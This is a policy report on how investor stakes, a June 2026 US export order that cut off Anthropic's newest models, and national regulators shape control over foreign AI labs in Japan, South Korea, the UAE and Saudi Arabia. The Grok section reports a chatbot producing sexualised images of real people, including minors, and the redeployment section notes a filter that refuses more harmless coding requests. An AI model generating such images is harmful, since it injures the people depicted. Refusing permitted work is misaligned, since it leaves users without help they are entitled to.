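OpenAI gives its investors little formal power either. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the company in which SoftBank and MGX own shares. A shareholder with SoftBank's 13% stake could usually expect to influence at least one board appointment, but at OpenAI it would have to persuade the foundation.

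Humain's position is weaker still, because its xAI stake is now a small stake in SpaceX, a listed rocket and satellite business that Elon Musk runs.

American law also discourages foreign investors from asking for more. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a company that works on critical technologies if the investor gets a board seat, a board observer or access to non-public technical information. A Gulf state fund that asked to see a lab's unpublished safety tests could therefore face a national security review, which it avoids by remaining a passive investor.

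A stake in a listed company also brings little private information. US rules generally stop a listed company from giving investors important financial news before the public, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. A regulator in Seoul can read Anthropic's prospectus, including its computing contracts and governance rules, whether or not SK Telecom owns shares. But the prospectus does not show how much compute Anthropic used to train a particular model, which the ministry would need to know to apply South Korea's AI Basic Act.

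### What 1% of Anthropic could decide

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. A one percent stake, about 180 million shares, was worth $17.5 billion. A day later, the price was $88.91 and the stake was worth $16 billion.

Suppose a Gulf fund held 1% of Anthropic in Class A shares. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting shares, so Class A shares make up at most two-thirds. The Gulf fund would own about 1.5% of the Class A shares. Since that class has 49.9% of the general vote, the Gulf fund would have about 0.75% of that vote.

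If the fund proposed that Anthropic give the fund's government safety test results before every release, the founders could defeat the proposal with their special share, even if every Class A holder supported it. Even if the proposal passed, it would probably not bind Anthropic. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, leaves a company's management to its board, so shareholder proposals of this kind are normally only advisory. The fund also could not vote on the trust's four directors or outvote the founders on the other three.

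If a majority of the founders could not agree on how to vote their share, its votes would be split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. That would double the fund's weight to 1.5%, but the fund would still need allies with more than 30 times its holding to win a vote.

$17.5 billion would pay for nearly half a gigawatt of data centre capacity at Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE. The owner of a data centre can write reporting duties into the lease and refuse to renew it. Shares are easier to sell and have recently earned far more, but they give a government less control over what a lab does on its territory.

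### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered these questions before the company accepted MGX as a major investor. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He disliked that this would probably enrich authoritarian leaders, but he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that access to this money would greatly help Anthropic remain a frontier lab.

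Amodei wanted investors who would receive financial returns but no power over the company. He thought building large data centres in the Gulf was more dangerous than accepting such investment, because authoritarian governments would then control the hardware. He also recognised that an investor could gain influence without formal rights. If a lab expects a fund to invest in its next round, it may hesitate to refuse the fund's other requests. He wanted to raise as much as possible without conditions and refuse if investors asked for more.

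Anthropic then took a lot of Gulf money. MGX already owned shares when it co-led the February 2026 round, which valued the company at $380 billion, and it invested again in May at a $965 billion valuation. The share structure in the November offering meets Amodei's condition about formal power, since MGX's votes cannot outweigh the founders'. No public evidence shows whether MGX asked for anything else.

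Anthropic now depends less on future investment from any one fund. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale. By comparison, its contractual commitments for the 12 months from the end of September were $70.7 billion. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, so Anthropic could easily have replaced MGX as a buyer.

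OpenAI is probably more exposed to pressure from its investors. It was still private when MGX's directors reviewed the investment in October, although it was preparing for a possible listing. Gulf News reported in November that OpenAI's operating loss had grown even as its quarterly revenue reached a record $10 billion. OpenAI's customers in Abu Dhabi have also included Mubadala, which helped found MGX, since Altman's agreements there on 2 November. If OpenAI wants more money from Abu Dhabi, it will be asking a small group of state-linked institutions that includes several of its customers.

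### Whether a stake gives a state influence

The argument that owning shares lets a middle power influence a lab depends on three premises:

1. The government can tell the investor what to do.
2. The investor has something the lab needs and could refuse to provide.
3. The investor would use this to ask for safety information or guaranteed access to models, even at some cost to its returns.

In the Gulf, the government can probably direct the investor. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in October 2026 that Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser who also controls G42, chairs MGX's board. The Saudi state controls Humain. But the Japanese government does not control SoftBank, and the South Korean government does not control SK Telecom. Ministers can press either company through permits, subsidies and regulation, but its private shareholders would object if it gave up profit to help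 with a government's AI policy.

An investor's most plausible source of influence is money that the lab needs. That influence is strongest before the investor pays, because shareholders can sell their shares but cannot ask the company for their money back. SoftBank could have attached conditions to its final $10 billion for OpenAI if its agreement allowed this, but it has now paid. MGX can still offer to invest in the next round.

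A business partner may have more leverage than a shareholder. Zinner points out that Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers set when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. These contracts give the suppliers rights that their shares do not, although Zinner adds that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. If SK Telecom builds the Korean data centre it is discussing with Anthropic, it could put a reporting clause in the lease, which it could never win with 0.2% of the shares.

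The investors also seem to want other things. MGX said of Anthropic's May round that the funding would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". But the October board review, as Gulf News describes it, noted Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth and does not appear to have covered safety. SK Telecom said in late October that it would not sell its Anthropic stake because cooperation was its main purpose, according to 정 (2026), in *[앤스로픽, 상장] SKT, 지분가치 4.5조~6조..."지분 매도 없다. 협력 목적 커*. On 4 November it told analysts that it would consider its data-centre plans and funding needs when deciding how to use the proceeds of a possible sale.

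SK Telecom probably cannot sell until mid-May 2027, when an analyst expects restrictions on early shareholders to end, according to 성 (2026), in *[특징주] SKT, 앤트로픽 상장 후 차익 매물⋯8%대 '급락'*. At the first-day price, its stake would cover more than two-thirds of the cost of the first phase of SK's data centre in Ulsan. Selling the shares to help fund the data centre may serve South Korea better than keeping them in the hope of influencing Anthropic.

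The best evidence that stakes bring influence is about business. SK Telecom's chief executive said in June that the company's early investment had earned it the chance to invest again (안, 2026, *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것*). The investment may also have helped SK Telecom get its preliminary data-centre agreement with Anthropic the next month, although Anthropic's need for SK Hynix's memory chips could explain the agreement just as well.

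None of these investors is publicly known to have gotten a lab to change a safety policy or share test results with a government, though they may have asked privately. A stake also does not bind the US government. MGX and SK Telecom already owned shares in Anthropic when Washington briefly cut off foreign customers from the company's newest models in June 2026.

### Whether a stake discourages regulation

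The opposite worry is that a government with money in a lab will not want to regulate it. This argument also has three premises:

1. Officials, or the state they work for, gain when the lab becomes more valuable.
2. A national safety rule would noticeably reduce the lab's value.
3. Officials would give that loss more weight than the harm the rule could prevent.

The UAE fits the first premise best. Sheikh Tahnoun also heads the council that shapes Abu Dhabi's AI policy, so if the council proposed strict testing rules for OpenAI, he would be regulating a company that MGX has invested in and that is G42's main tenant at Stargate UAE. The Saudi state has a similar overlap, since it owns Humain and would also write the rules for xAI.

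In Japan and South Korea, the state's interest is indirect. Ministers may want SoftBank and SK Telecom to prosper for the sake of jobs, tax revenue and the stock market. But the companies would have to lobby for lighter rules, and other companies could lobby against them, as SB Intuitions did when it asked that foreign AI services face the same duties as Japanese ones.

How much a rule would reduce the lab's value depends on the rule. Suppose the UAE required safety reports that cost Anthropic $50 million a year to prepare, and investors therefore valued the company at $1 billion less, 20 times the yearly cost. An investor with a 1% stake would lose $10 million, which is 0.05% of MGX's gain on Anthropic. It would be strange for a government to abandon a useful rule to avoid such a small loss.

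A rule that kept a new model off the market for months could be much more expensive. If it cut Anthropic's value by 5%, the same investor would lose $875 million. A 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost SoftBank about $5.5 billion, nearly as much as it reported losing last quarter. A stake therefore does little to discourage a government from imposing reporting duties, but it could discourage one from delaying or blocking a dangerous model.

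A small market acting alone cannot do much damage to a lab, since the lab can leave or release the model elsewhere. The UAE could do more than most, because the chips in Stargate UAE probably belong to G42. But the data centre also gives Abu Dhabi a stronger reason for restraint than its OpenAI shares do, because MGX could sell the shares to another investor, while G42 would have to find a new tenant for a gigawatt of computing.

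An owner who considered only returns would want less safety than the public does, because most victims of a large AI accident would not be shareholders and the owners would bear only part of the damage. Long-term owners still have some reason to want safety rules, since a serious accident would destroy more value than a testing programme would. MGX also owns parts of three rival labs, so a rule that slowed all of them equally would not change which one won customers.

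The evidence so far does not support a strong version of the argument that a stake in a frontier lab discourages a country from regulating such labs. SoftBank paid its last instalment to OpenAI on 1 October 2026, and four weeks later the Japanese government's working group began designing binding duties for frontier labs. SK Telecom already owned Anthropic shares when South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, and the law still included a duty for developers of the largest models. That duty is weak, but the documented pressure to soften the law came from startups and trade associations.

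The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no binding safety rules for frontier models, which is consistent with the argument. But neither had such rules before its state-backed investors bought shares in these labs, so the shares cannot be why the rules were missing in the first place. They might be part of the reason neither state has adopted rules since, but neither publishes enough about its policymaking to show whether they are.

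Abu Dhabi could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning model testing to a body whose members have no role in MGX or G42, and by publishing the body's findings. That would be difficult because one member of the ruling family oversees the investments, the data centres and AI policy.

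## The June 2026 US order that cut off Anthropic's newest models

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were not exempt, even though they owned shares in the company. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, and the government lifted the order after 18 days.

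### From Mythos Preview to the shutdown

The three Korean companies had just joined Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity models so they can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. The project began in early April with about 50 partners and Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Those partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

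On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many run power, water, healthcare or communications systems, or maintain software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to only a small number of Glasswing partners. On Wednesday Anthropic called for the US government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

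At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to withdraw them from "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models kept working.

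### Anthropic's objection and the legal basis

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to every frontier lab would stop nearly all new releases. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute, with a fair and open process based on technical facts.

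Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the weakness, since it had confidentially filed for its share offering the month before. But its later tests support its case, because they found that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could do what had worried the government. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

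Two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit a new model too, which suggests that its concern went beyond Anthropic. The order could otherwise look like retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

A US official confirmed to Reuters that the order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department, and AFP's *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) cites an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. Anthropic said the government cited "national security authorities", but did not name the statute. US export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the order applied to staff in San Francisco. The department can impose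 a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. If it used that power here, foreign governments had no warning and no draft rule to comment on.

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the June order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The Biden administration's unenforced rule had covered model weights. A Japanese bank that uses Fable 5 sends requests to Anthropic's servers and gets answers back, without ever receiving the weights. The June order treated even this remote access as something the government could forbid.

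### How the restrictions ended

On Friday 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners, having told the government who was taking part. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners.

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request and expected a wider one within weeks. It did not want such limits to become the long-term default, because they kept the best tools from users who needed them, including "global partners". OpenAI described a request and no formal order, so a foreign ministry would have had even less to challenge than in Anthropic's case. Winter-Levy, however, writes that the government barred the public release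 and later removed the restriction.

The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on the evening of Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company had done and promised:

- It trained a new filter that blocks the reported weakness in over 99% of cases, but also refuses more harmless coding requests.
- It will give US government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
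- It will tell the US government quickly about serious misuse and ways round its safeguards.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, and some extend earlier work, so it is unclear how many the government demanded. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

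All the specific promises on testing and information went to the US government, which therefore gained more oversight of Anthropic. US allies regained access to the models, but none of the promises gives Japan or South Korea early access to a model or notice before a withdrawal. Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, by comparison, leaves developers to assess their own models.

Foreign Glasswing partners also waited longer for Mythos 5 than American ones. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. The next day it said both models were available again but gave no separate date for partners abroad.

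### What the four countries lost

Japan joined Glasswing through its finance ministry. Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) reported in May that the country's three largest banks would receive Mythos. On 2 June the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had access to Mythos Preview. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she refused to name the banks. She credited US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told her three weeks earlier that access would take about two weeks, and said the two countries had honoured their commitment. She did not mention any promise about how long the access would last.

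The order came ten days later. At a press conference on 16 June, also published by the Financial Services Agency, Katayama said Japan had not yet received an official explanation from the United States. She called a possible suspension "not necessarily a major issue", because Japan was still setting up its tests. She was more worried that three days of worldwide release might already have increased the risk of attacks. If Washington controlled what information Japan could have, she wanted Japan to be treated as well as any other country.

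Japan responded immediately by speeding up its work with other American companies. Katayama wanted to accelerate testing with a second supplier, apparently OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Japan could already use. OpenAI's chief technology officer and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, who was working with OpenAI on defensive AI, were both in Japan that day. On 24 June Katayama met an Alphabet executive about CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs software flaws.

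The cabinet's second AI plan followed on 14 July. Its aim of keeping systems running if a supplier fails could be a response to the June order, but the government was already revising the plan before the order, and no public statement appears to link the two.

In South Korea, the known Glasswing members were Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which joined on behalf of the science ministry. *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* (Shin, 2026) reports that they had received their access credentials but had not started using the model. A ministry official said the government was checking the facts and discussing a response through a body led by the National Security Office. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that the government had announced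 an emergency system centred on that office on 29 May, before the order.

Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential AI secretary, responded to the order by writing that "this kind of thing can keep happening at any time" and that countries need their own capabilities for emergencies. By November he was standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, so his view now carries official weight. But South Korea had begun its competition for a national AI model a year before the order. President Lee is also not known to have asked Anthropic's chief executive for guaranteed access when they met in July.

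It is unclear whether the Japanese and Korean partners lost Mythos Preview, the model they had joined to use and had just received. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, but Korean newspapers described the members as cut off. Katayama did not make clear whether Japan could still use the Preview. Both countries certainly lost Fable 5, which anyone could use until 12 June, and any chance of moving to Mythos 5 while the order lasted.

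No Emirati or Saudi organisation is publicly known to have been in the June expansion. Free Press Journal names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but Anthropic did not publish a full list. No public reaction from either Gulf government is on record. Fable 5 users in Dubai and Riyadh lost access to the model, as did users everywhere else.

| Country | Known members of the June expansion | Official reaction | Policy change that officials tied to the order |
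|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | The government and some banks, which it did not name | Asked Washington for an explanation and equal treatment; sped up work with other US suppliers | None found |
| South Korea | Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, Korea Internet & Security Agency | Checked the facts; talks led by the National Security Office | None found |
| UAE | None known | None on record | None found |
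| Saudi Arabia | None known | None on record | None found |

The UAE has since become more dependent on an American lab. In November it agreed to use OpenAI's models in government bodies, schools and its state oil company, less than five months after Washington showed it could withdraw such models.

### How a country can lose a model it hosts

If the US government issued the same order in 2028 for an OpenAI model running at Stargate UAE, OpenAI would have to stop serving Emirati users. The Emirati company G42 would probably own the chips, its subsidiary would have built the data centre, and the electricity would be Emirati. But the order would bind OpenAI and depend on users' nationality, regardless of where the servers were. In June, Anthropic's request to Amazon applied to all of Amazon's regions, including Tokyo, Seoul and the UAE.

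The Emirati government could try to keep the model running by force, since the weights would be on machines in its territory. But a lab can encrypt the weights and keep the keys elsewhere, and running a frontier model without the engineers who built it is difficult. Seizing the model would also endanger the supply of American chips that the rest of the site depends on.

Unlike refusing a chip licence, which stops a country from adding chips, withdrawing a model takes away something customers already use. The June withdrawal took a few hours, far too little time for a country to build an alternative.

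The financial loss to the host depends on whether it can use the chips for something else. If the owners write off Stargate UAE's estimated cost of $37.9 billion evenly over five years, leaving the whole site idle for 18 days would waste about $370 million. An order like the one in June would cost the owners much less, because OpenAI could run its older models on the chips or G42 could rent them to someone else.

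The users would have fewer options if they had reorganised their work around one model, as ADNOC might once it relies on OpenAI's agents for planning.

### Why June did little damage

No bank, company or ministry in the four countries is known to have suffered serious harm from the order, which interrupted access to Fable 5 for 18 days. The model had been available for only three days before that, so hardly anyone depended on it yet, and the Korean members of Glasswing had not begun their work.

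Nobody outside the talks could know on 12 June that the interruption would last 18 days. *Anthropic confident of re-enabling Mythos, Fable 5 access 'in coming days'* (Park, 2026) reports that an Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul the models could return shortly. Fable 5 came back 13 days after that report. The length of the interruption depended on negotiations between Anthropic and the US government, in which Japan and South Korea had no known part. Hospitals and banks therefore have to plan for outages whose end they cannot predict.

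The order probably ended sooner because it also cut off Anthropic's American customers, which gave American businesses a reason to want the models back. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, advises companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Dean Ball, a former White House official, expected users to have to prove their citizenship. If labs build such checks, a future order could apply to foreigners alone, and American customers would have much less reason to object. The staged return of Mythos 5 already favoured American organisations, which got access first.

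Another objection is that users could have moved to open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. Anthropic's tests give this some support. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese lab that has released earlier Kimi models as open weights, matched Fable 5 on the behaviour that had worried the government. But that behaviour was easy to match, so the result is little evidence that Kimi could do the harder work of finding unknown flaws in a bank's software, which Glasswing members wanted Mythos for.

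Companies in Asia quickly offered replacements, two of which Constantin (2026) describes in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, launched Fugu, which coordinates several existing models and, the company says, matches Fable 5 on benchmarks. 360 Security, in Beijing, launched a tool for finding software flaws and compares it to Mythos. If some of the models Fugu coordinates are American, a wider US order could cut those off too. A Japanese bank would be reluctant to let a Beijing security firm search its systems for weaknesses.

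For ordinary office work, the easiest substitutes were Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were all American and still available. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark while producing about a third as much text, which suggests it would have been a closer replacement for cybersecurity work. But from 26 to 30 June, the US government was limiting the newest models from both labs, and Japan's plan to switch between suppliers helps least in that situation.

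How much a country loses therefore depends on the gap between the best American models and the best ones it can run itself, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If so, most users could wait. Cyber defence is the exception, because a bank that waits for an equivalent open-weight model will get it at the same time as the people trying to break into its systems.

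## What national authorities can make a foreign AI company do

The US government could cut off Anthropic's newest models with a single letter because Anthropic is an American company. South Korea, Japan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have to regulate such companies from outside, and the companies often have no models, training records or engineers in the country. The four governments have five main tools, listed from weakest to strongest.

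| Tool | What it needs to work on a company abroad | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | A willing lab, and testers skilled enough to use the access | Anthropic's memorandum with South Korea's science ministry |
| Request for information | A reason for the company to answer, such as a penalty for silence | Questions to X about Grok, January 2026 |
| Order to correct | A law that the company has broken, and a local representative or partner through whom to press it | South Korea's order to Alipay's Singapore company to destroy a model |
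| Fine | Local assets or income, or the threat of something worse | South Korea's fine on TikTok |
| Suspension of the service | Power over local app stores or internet providers | Indonesia's block on Grok |

Fines are hard to collect across borders because courts in one country generally refuse to enforce another government's fines. A company with no subsidiary or bank account in the country that fined it pays only if it wants to keep doing business there. Suspending a service requires much less cooperation from the company. Apple and Google run the app stores and have local businesses to protect, and internet providers need national licences, so an authority can get them to remove or block the service even if the AI company never replies. Determined users can still get round a block, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

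### Grok in January 2026

Grok is xAI's chatbot, built into the social network X. Elon Musk controls both companies. Around the new year, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Reuters reported on 3 January that it was producing large numbers of nearly nude images of real people, some of them minors (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). News organisations estimated that there were millions of explicit images.

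On 14 January South Korea's media commission told X to put safeguards in place, draw up a plan to keep minors away from harmful content and report on the results (Asia Business Daily, *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Requests Safety Measures for Youth Protection*). The commission also asked about Grok's training data, its content filters and who was accountable for the service (AJP, *Korea moves fast on Grok as global deepfake backlash grows*). It could contact X through the youth protection officer X already had, as Korean internet law requires.

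The AI Basic Act did not apply because it took effect eight days later. Its main rule on deepfakes would only have required a label, which does little to help the woman shown.

South Korea's privacy commission also opened a preliminary review, first to decide whether the matter fell within its powers (Digital Watch's *Grok faces regulatory scrutiny in South Korea over explicit AI content*). In February it joined other data protection authorities in a statement on AI-generated content (Asia Business Daily's *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns*). It has not publicly announced a finding against xAI.

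Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve Grok's safeguards and sent it written questions. On 16 January the minister responsible for AI, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not responded and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures (Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026)). According to a Kyodo report carried by Bernama, officials might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act. The Act allowed little more than guidance, and officials do not appear to have issued any.

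Officials later complained that some companies, which they did not name, had not cooperated with inquiries under the Act. X may have been one of them. The bill outlined in November 2026 would not help much in a similar case, because it leaves sexual deepfakes to existing law.

No regulator in the UAE or Saudi Arabia is publicly known to have acted, though both countries had the means to. Both governments routinely block websites with sexual content, and Saudi Arabia can also fine foreign companies under its data protection law.

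Saudi Arabia was also xAI's data-centre partner, and Humain and Abu Dhabi's MGX had invested in it. There is no evidence that these interests made either government reluctant to act, though they could have. Many governments with no stake in xAI also took no public action, and officials in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi may have complained privately.

### What xAI changed, and why

xAI first limited image generation and editing to paying users. Late on 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid (Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also said it would stop users from generating such images of real people in places where the law forbids them. A country with a clear ban could therefore get a stricter version of Grok without negotiating for it.

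South Korea and Japan probably had little to do with the change. South Korea made its request only hours before X's announcement, and Japan disclosed its own two days later. Indonesia and Malaysia had already become the first countries to block Grok (Arab News, *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes*), and Britain's media regulator had already opened an investigation. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) called the change a rare win for regulators.

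Indonesia restored access after X promised stronger safeguards, but warned that it could block Grok again. The block gave Indonesia leverage that Japan did not get from its unanswered questions. Canada's investigation took longer but revealed more. Its privacy commissioner opened the investigation on 15 January and published the results in June (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). The commissioner judged the companies' fixes insufficient, which the companies dispute. Canada doesn't host xAI's models either, so the models' location doesn't explain why the Korean and Japanese inquiries produced so little.

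### DeepSeek and the power to suspend

South Korea had gone further a year earlier against the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek. DeepSeek launched its app without a Korean office and appointed a local representative only after the privacy commission began asking questions. The commission then advised DeepSeek to suspend the app until it complied with the Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek agreed, and on 15 February 2025 the Korean app stores stopped offering the app.

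People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy terms, let users keep their prompts out of training, and returned to app stores on 28 April.

This was formally a recommendation, but DeepSeek had good reason to accept it. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's turnover, and the commission has used its powers against foreign firms. In January 2025 it fined the payment company Kakao Pay, which had passed data on about 40 million users to Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that estimated whether customers of Apple's services would have enough money to pay. The commission also fined Apple and ordered Alipay's Singapore company to destroy the model, according to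 its own account (PIPC 2025). IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* presents the destruction order as a leading example of privacy enforcement worldwide.

Alipay's model was a small scoring tool that depended on a Korean partner for its data. The commission would have no practical way to check that an American lab had obeyed an order to delete every copy of a frontier model.

The privacy commission had a simpler case against DeepSeek than it would have had against xAI. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. It was unclear whether the law covered Grok's images, and xAI had changed Grok before the review began. Politics may also have mattered, because several Korean ministries had already barred DeepSeek from their computers over security concerns. But the commission has also fined Apple, so it does not penalize only Chinese companies.

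### Fines that reach foreign companies

In July 2026 the commission fined Singapore-based TikTok 10.3 billion won ($7 million) for collecting data on people's activity on other websites and apps to target ads (The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026)). In October the media regulator fined Google and Apple a combined 63.7 billion won ($47.6 million) over how they require app developers to take payments (Jie's *Google, Apple hit with W63.7b fine in Korea's app store crackdown* (2026)).

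The TikTok fine is over 340 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act, and the Google and Apple fines together are over 2,000 times that maximum. All three companies are foreign, so the low maximum in the AI law is the National Assembly's choice, not a consequence of dependence on foreign companies. However, the regulator took three years to fine Google and Apple after announcing its intention in October 2023, and a lab may replace its models several times in three years.

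Dependence on a foreign company's AI weakens a government's power to suspend the service more than it weakens its other powers. Koreans who lost access to DeepSeek could switch to ChatGPT. But Anthropic (2026) reports that the internet company Naver has given Anthropic's coding tool to its entire engineering organisation, and that LG's IT services arm is rolling out Claude to thousands of employees. If South Korea suspended Claude over a safety breach, some of its largest companies would immediately have to change how they work. Anthropic would lose one market, and it would know how much the government wanted to avoid the suspension.

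A threat of partial suspension would be more credible. The government could stop new downloads of an app, as it did with DeepSeek, or block only the dangerous function. Indonesia blocked Grok without blocking X, which made its threat easier to carry out.

### What the testing agreements promise

Fines and suspensions mostly come after harm has occurred. Testing a model before release could prevent some of that harm, but none of the four countries can compel a lab to hand over an unreleased model, so they rely on agreements instead.

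Japan's AI safety institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, agreeing to exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate their models' capabilities and risks (Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025)). The institute's memorandum with OpenAI, signed on 29 May 2026, is looser. It commits the parties to "explore opportunities for cooperation" and exchange views on testing, benchmarks and cybersecurity (Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026)). Neither published summary includes a commitment to give the institute access to any model, before or after release.

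On the day of the first signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who thanked him for cooperating with the institute and said she hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of Japanese Cabinet Office slides on strengthening the institute, describes the meeting. A prime minister who wants both cooperation and investment from the same company may not press hard for testing rights, though nothing in the slides indicates that Japan asked for any and gave them up.

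South Korea's memorandum with Anthropic is more concrete. Anthropic and the country's AI safety institute agreed to evaluate models and autonomous agents together, including by red-teaming agents and testing safety and misuse in Korean. They will also look for security flaws, including in the financial sector, and share information about cyber threats. DigitalToday's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* reports that the ministry has similar ties with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, but does not list xAI.

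The two sides signed the memorandum in June 2026, when Anthropic opened its Seoul office. In July, however, Amodei told President Lee Jae Myung that a memorandum on AI security and the cyber industry would be signed. He may have meant a second document, but no second signing is known. The June date also means that Anthropic promised to help test its models within days of the US order that cut off access to the newest ones.

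Public accounts of the Korean memorandum do not say whether testing would happen before or after release. Testers could easily test a model in Korean after it goes on sale, using the same access as any customer. That would still be useful, since safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages, but testers would find problems only after users could already encounter them.

In May the ministry had also asked Anthropic to share information before disclosing software vulnerabilities, according to DigitalToday's *Govt asks Anthropic to share info ahead of vulnerability disclosure*. The memorandum covers sharing threat information, but the ministry's account mentions no promise to tell Korea first.

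### Thirty people in Tokyo

The Japanese institute could do little with an unreleased model even if it had access to one. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute lacked the staff and money to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and that it did not check for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The Cabinet Office said these shortages had left the institute mainly writing guides for companies.

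The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also had other jobs. Its executive director is also the group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. The institute received 380 million yen (about $2.4 million) from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, compared with £100 million in initial funding for Britain's institute.

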